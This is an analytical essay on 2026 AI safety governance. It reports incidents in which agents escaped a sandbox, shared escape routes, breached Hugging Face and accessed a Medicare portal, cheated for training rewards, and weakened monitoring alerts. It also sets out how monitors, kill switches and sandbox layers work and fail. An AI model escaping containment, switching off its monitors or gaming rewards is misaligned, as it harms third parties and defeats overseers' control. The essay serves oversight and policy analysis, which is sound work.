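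Three investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. In aviation, by contrast, accident investigators don't need the manufacturer's invitation to investigate or its help to read the flight recorder.

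### The Medicare portal and other cases

In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access like this can do harm even if the agent changes nothing, because nobody can make a copied file private again. The owner of such a portal also depends on the agent's developer for much of what it needs to know, such as whether the agent stored the files elsewhere or they ended up in training data. The owner's logs may record a visit without showing that the visitor was an AI agent.

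Anthropic has revealed that its Claude models breached three companies during misconfigured evaluations (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents of its own and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

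### Hazards, privileges and layers

OpenAI considered the hazard of uncontrolled internet access when it designed the sandbox, but it doesn't seem to have planned for agents that shared discoveries, or for what a very persistent agent might do with a task it couldn't solve. A hazard analysis could have identified both. One remedy is to remove impossible tasks, but a test needs some unsolved tasks to measure progress, and nobody can always tell which of those are impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

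The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70 percent, and the others could then learn how through a shared message channel. To keep the group's chance below 5 percent, each agent's chance would have to be below about 1 in 23,000. Showing this would take about 70,000 trials without an escape, by the rule of three. It is encouraging that some agents refused to join the attack, but a barrier has to stop the ones that don't refuse.

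*Least privilege* means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its task. In July, many research workloads shared the same credentials for the package server, which had more internet access than any agent was supposed to have. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads after the 5 July alert. It has since cut standing privileges more widely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also believes that frontier models should train without any live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

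The July tests also lacked several layers that protect OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave out some layers, since they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests without changing the results. It already used monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of its training, but didn't run them on these tests. Uber had similarly disabled its test car's factory braking without making sure anything else would stop the car in time.

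OpenAI now puts high-risk workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the larger computer cluster. This should help, provided the layers don't depend on the same service, which would make another common-cause failure possible.

### Monitors and the authority to stop

In OpenAI's expanded monitoring, one set of detectors looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and investigating agents decide whether to alert a person. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

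When OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). Responders have 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false, so they would have had more than 29 hours left before the breach. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next incident.

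A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was fast, but the model already had internet access. Monitoring can prevent harm only if detection, the decision and the shutdown together take less time than the harm takes to occur. A drone's monitor makes the same calculation with its stopping distance.

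A monitor also mustn't share the agent's weaknesses or be open to its interference. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts for a system that monitored model behaviour. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The most basic remedy is to keep the monitor's code and settings where the agents can't change them. A reviewer model of the same family may also share the agent's mistakes, as with the clinic's self-checking filter, and reading the agent's reasoning reveals its intentions only if the agent writes them down. Detectors that track the agent's internal activity depend less on what it writes, so they may be somewhat more independent, though nobody has shown by how much.

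On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and could have stopped the run, but chose to let it continue. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

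OpenAI has said less about notifying those affected. Its plan sets deadlines for internal alerts, but for outside notices it says only that the company will clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", with no deadline. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face might have had six weeks to prepare if someone had followed this up and told the company.

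### Pausing and starting again

OpenAI also paused much of its work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced it had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

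The difficult decision after a pause is when to start again, as with Waymo's return to the freeways. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July after fixing the problems it had found, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The repairs dealt with known flaws, but the people in charge didn't yet know that the agents were cooperating or had left the sandbox before. Before restarting, OpenAI could have required a separate team to try to break out of the repaired sandbox using agents as capable as those under test, as it now does continuously.

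### Safety cases for frontier AI

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before July, but to justify running 1,200 agents in it, someone also has to argue that the test covered what those agents might do. The UN regulation will require carmakers to make such an argument, called a safety case. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed safety cases for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues wanted a structured explanation of why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

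The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then developed templates based on Clymer and colleagues' types of argument. One is an *inability* argument, that a model can't carry out a dangerous cyberattack. Another is a *control* argument, that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. OpenAI couldn't have relied on an inability argument in July, because the tests were meant to find out how well its models could hack. A control argument would have needed at least three claims.

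- The agents can't reach the internet. OpenAI had validated the sandbox, but agents had got out in May.
- If they get out, someone will notice quickly. Suitable monitors existed but weren't running on these tests.
- Whoever notices will stop the test. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue after an alert.

By 7 July, OpenAI had evidence against all three claims somewhere in the company. A safety case written in April and never updated would have included only the second problem.

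### Safety at release and safety throughout

This is close to the main criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper argues that most safety cases for frontier AI try to show that a finished system is safe to release, whereas established safety engineering builds the case from the first design decisions until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that.

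The July breach supports them. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could message one another and reach the internet. OpenAI also found that cheating had earned rewards in training and had become more common. A safety case that covered only the sandbox would have missed this, and one that began with the finished model might have missed it too.

Feakins and colleagues also find arguments missing from some of the cases. One template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. In July, the missing argument might have been an explanation of why a sandbox that one agent couldn't escape would also hold a thousand agents that shared their discoveries.

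The proposals can apply to more than release decisions. Buhl and colleagues include development in their definition, and Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about further training. Other researchers have suggested a separate safety case for each stage. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases can hide how one stage affects the next. This is a reasonable objection, but separate cases could still work if a problem found at one stage automatically reopened the cases for the others.

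A stronger reply is that AI developers can't yet predict how a change in training will affect an agent's behaviour as confidently as an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change an engine's strength. They therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than aircraft engineers do. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer, and their worked example draws its evidence from published research rather than from one real model. The example shows how to organise a through-life case, but not whether any developer could complete one convincingly. Even so, developers can record training decisions and incidents from the start without a complete theory of how models learn.

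Frontier AI also makes it harder to say what risk is tolerable. If a possible harm is the end of humanity, some people would treat its severity as infinite, so even a tiny probability would make the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This avoids the problem of infinite risk, but somebody still has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

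### OpenAI's position on training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). This is slightly weaker than requiring safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

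OpenAI's proposed safeguards include removing tasks that reward cheating, storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. They cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run would hold them accountable for the safety case and any incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

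By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. These steps answer much of the criticism that the safety argument begins too late. The vetoes are also useful, though everyone who holds one works for OpenAI.

OpenAI has more recently proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom, it would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because the agents that drove the July attack were using an unusually large amount of reasoning. A model could become much more dangerous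 without crossing a perplexity limit, so the other evaluations would have to detect the increased danger.

### Whether a written case improves judgement

Some researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, had earlier argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's reasoning worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worried that a developer could stop testing once it had one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues describe both objections and reply that they apply to badly made cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Safety engineers expect a good case to include evidence collected throughout a system's life.

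The reply is right about what a safety case should be, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry will produce one. People who have to argue that a system is safe have a reason to look for supporting evidence and explain away warnings. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the industry needed to look beyond rules to its culture. He is one former employee, but he knew how the company produced its safety documents.

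One possible remedy is a *risk case*, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. But they also say risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, which makes the rejection weak evidence against using the two together. In July, someone assigned to argue against the restart would have had a reason to ask other teams whether agents had got out before.

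Companies could also test whether written safety cases help reviewers. They could give one group a safety case with several serious gaps planted in it, give another group the same evidence without the argument, and count the gaps each group finds. If reviewers with the written case found fewer, Greenblatt's worry would be justified for that kind of document. If they found more, the company would have a reason to write safety cases and would know which gaps its reviewers still tend to miss.

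## Laws that decide who checks AI systems

The managers who can veto OpenAI's training runs on safety grounds all work for OpenAI. Several new laws and agreements bring outsiders into such decisions, on very different terms. A useful comparison covers who writes the standard, who checks whether a company meets it, who pays the checker, and who can stop deployment.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who can stop deployment |
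|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The EU and its standards bodies | Often the company itself, sometimes an outside body | The company | National authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on topics the state lists | An outside auditor, every year | The developer | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors propose methods, and the state sets criteria for auditors | An outside auditor, if a company hires one | Usually the company | Nobody |
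| White House accord | The companies that signed it | An internal team and an outside auditor | Presumably the company | The company |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to ordinary product regulation. It puts strict duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit and grading students.

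The provider, usually the company that built the system, must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse. It must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The system must also be suitably accurate and robust, but the Act gives no figures, so technical standards have to supply much of the detail.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. For example, a company can declare its software for ranking job applicants compliant without an outside review. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied the EU's recognised standards. AI in a medical device goes through the device's approval process, which involves an outside body for riskier devices.

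The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a good reason to delay a test that depends on those standards, but a weaker reason to delay risk management, because a company can look for hazards and record them without a standard.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that assessments under the Act are occasional and based on documents, so it is hard to verify that a system still complies once it is on the market. The paper proposes a revocable certificate for each deployment, such as one system in one hospital for one clinical function. The system would have to pass in each of five areas, including risk, human control and the quality of its records. A high score in one area couldn't make up for a low score in another, so a good average couldn't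 hide a weakness, as Waymo's hid its record around school buses. But the scheme also requires a score out of 100 for how well a system's behaviour matches human goals, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

### Illinois audits developers against their own rules

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audits starting in January 2028. They apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

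Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model giving expert help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A wrong prescription or a robotaxi passing a school bus falls far outside this definition.

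The state lists ten topics for the framework, but the company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework. If a company sets its threshold for hacking ability much too high, it can still pass the audit by following that framework. As with MCAS, the mistake would be in the requirements, which this audit isn't designed to check.

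The rules on independence are stricter. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, although the company can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The company then publishes the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety.

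The act also lets the state's emergency management agency and attorney general see the report on request, but with redactions. A regulator that sees only what the company leaves in may know too little to challenge the company, as happened to the FAA with Boeing.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The version the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The publicity from a bad audit may worry companies more than the fine.

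The act covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from this use, normally every three months. They must also report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. But most categories of incident require a death, an injury or other actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior. The breach of Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, so the act might not have required OpenAI to report it.

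### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. A news report on the State Senate's *In The News* page describes them as the infrastructure for a voluntary system of outside review.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. A designated organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any particular model.

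Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations, but they may want to. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, but also to look for an easy one, so the designation criteria will matter a great deal.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. No one can work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the audited company with major responsibility for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe what the auditor could not examine. The agency can investigate complaints and remove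 an auditor from the register.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions of the bill, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward has a reason to be lenient.

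Registration is also weak evidence of skill. An auditor must describe its services, qualifications and methods, but the law doesn't require the agency to test any of them before registering it. SB 813 has a stronger expertise requirement for designated organisations. Illinois could borrow it, since its own act requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't name anyone to judge it. Together the two states have most of a working system, in which the law requires an audit and a public body decides who is qualified to do it.

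### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
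- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves (Kumari, in *US AI accord*). Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI assurance, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). California's register partly answers her question, but it won't exist until 2029.

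The layers are sensible, and a board committee could have helped at OpenAI, where different teams held different parts of the evidence before the July breach. But the external auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Someone also has to check whether those controls are enough, and the accord leaves that to the companies.

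Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company. Such evaluators could be more useful than an annual audit. One who had been at OpenAI since May might have connected the early warnings of the July breach.

Evaluators need to see incident reports as they come in, be free to publish without the company's approval, and have a contract that the company can't end because it dislikes their findings. They also need someone outside the company to tell, or their warnings may go no further than those of the Boeing employee who raised concerns about MCAS.

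### How responsibility divides in a hospital

Most of these arrangements focus on the company that trains the model, but several organisations can affect whether a patient is harmed. Suppose a hospital uses software to draft the list of medicines each patient should take after going home. A medical records company built the software on another company's general-purpose model, and a doctor approves every list.

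| Party | What it is best placed to do | What it should tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model's general weaknesses and control when it changes | Known weaknesses, and notice before each update |
| Records company | Analyse the hazards of discharge lists, add dose checks and test the whole product | Error rates for this use, and patients for whom the software is unsuitable |
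| Hospital | Choose the wards, give doctors enough time, track errors and switch the software off | Errors and near misses |
| Doctor | Compare the list with the patient's record and condition | Corrections, and cases where the software misled her |

Suppose the developer updates its model without notice, and the new version more often misses poor kidney function. The records company doesn't rerun its tests. The hospital, pleased with the time saved, has cut each doctor's review to two minutes. A doctor approves a dose that is too high for a patient's kidneys, and the patient is seriously ill a week later.

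The doctor's name is on the list, so she is the easiest person to blame. But the developer, the records company and the hospital each had an earlier chance to prevent the error, and acting then would have protected every patient. A fair division of responsibility gives each party the duties it has the knowledge and power to carry out. The doctor should be held responsible for ignoring a kidney result on her screen, but not for an update nobody told her about.

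The EU's AI Act divides duties roughly between the records company and the hospital. If the software counts as high-risk, the company must show that it is safe, and the hospital must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and suspend it if it appears dangerous. In Illinois, SB 315 would apply only to the model developer, and one patient's injury falls far short of its definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislature has addressed the hospital's part in a separate bill, AB 2575, on how health-care providers use AI to support clinical decisions (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*).

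The parties may also disagree about who sets the limits. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, one of its customers, clashed over Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its models. A developer can argue that it knows its model's weaknesses and shouldn't have to supply the model for purposes it considers wrong. A customer can reply that it knows its own work and is legally responsible for how it uses its tools, and a government department can add that elected officials should make such decisions. Tests can show whether a developer is right that its model is too unreliable for a task, but they can't settle whether anyone should use AI for that task at all. Unless a law settles that question, the outcome depends on which side needs the contract more.

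### Liability and insurance as the main check

Some people would rather rely on the courts. The newsletter decadeseven compares AI developers to carmakers, who can sell cars that aren't perfectly safe but have to pay for harm that a reasonable design would have prevented. The threat of a lawsuit changes what a company does well before a case reaches court. Insurers add to the pressure by asking about testing and past failures before they set a price, and investors have reason to ask the same questions.

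Insurers also have better incentives than auditors. An auditor hired by a developer may lose a client if it is too strict, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. Liability also covers the hospital's software as well as the frontier model, and nobody has to decide beforehand which uses are high-risk.

US courts haven't decided whether every AI system counts as a product, although a federal judge in 2025 let claims about the design of a Character.AI chatbot app proceed. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the Senate, would allow federal product liability claims over AI. California already bars defendants from avoiding liability simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

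Liability works well when one identifiable person suffers a serious injury with a traceable cause, but badly when many people each lose a little. If a chatbot's bad advice cost 200,000 people $100 each, the total loss would be $20 million, but few would sue over $100, and many would never learn that the chatbot was to blame. Lawyers can combine small claims into one case, but they first need evidence of what the chatbot told each person, and the company holds most of it.

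The other weak point is harm too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but it would cost the company more than it saved the company. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole trillion, and money can't undo the harm if people have died.

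Insurers have trouble pricing rare disasters. By the rule of three, 300 company-years without a disaster would show only that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 100, and the AI industry doesn't have 300 comparable company-years. Courts are also slow; the verdict against Tesla in *Benavides* came six years after the crash. Liability is therefore a good main check on the hospital's software, but for catastrophic risks someone has to check before the harm occurs.

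### Do audits protect large companies from competition?

A common objection to audit laws is that large companies can easily afford to comply and small ones can't. If an audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.4 percent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, and 20 percent if it were $10 million.

Illinois avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish basic information about them and report critical incidents, which costs much less than an audit. But a model from a company with $400 million in revenue may be just as dangerous as one from a larger rival. A better rule might require audits based on the model's abilities and set the fee based on the company's revenue.

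Audits can also help small companies. A hospital choosing between a famous supplier and an unknown one will often pick the famous one to be safe. An audit from a trusted body lets the unknown supplier show that its product is at least as good.

The objection is more convincing when applied to who writes the standards. Under the White House accord, six of the industry's largest companies will develop them together. Smaller laboratories had already complained in August that federal rules for frontier models were being handled privately, after the government met with large AI companies at the White House (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A large company in such a meeting could favour requirements that it already meets and its rivals would struggle with, perhaps without noticing. SB 813 makes this harder by requiring working groups that include safety experts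 and engineers from competing companies, and by requiring California to publish the criteria.

A state could charge developers for audits in proportion to their revenue and choose the auditors itself. Small companies would then pay little, and no auditor would depend on a developer for its next contract. The state would need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one, expertise that California has until 2028 to acquire.
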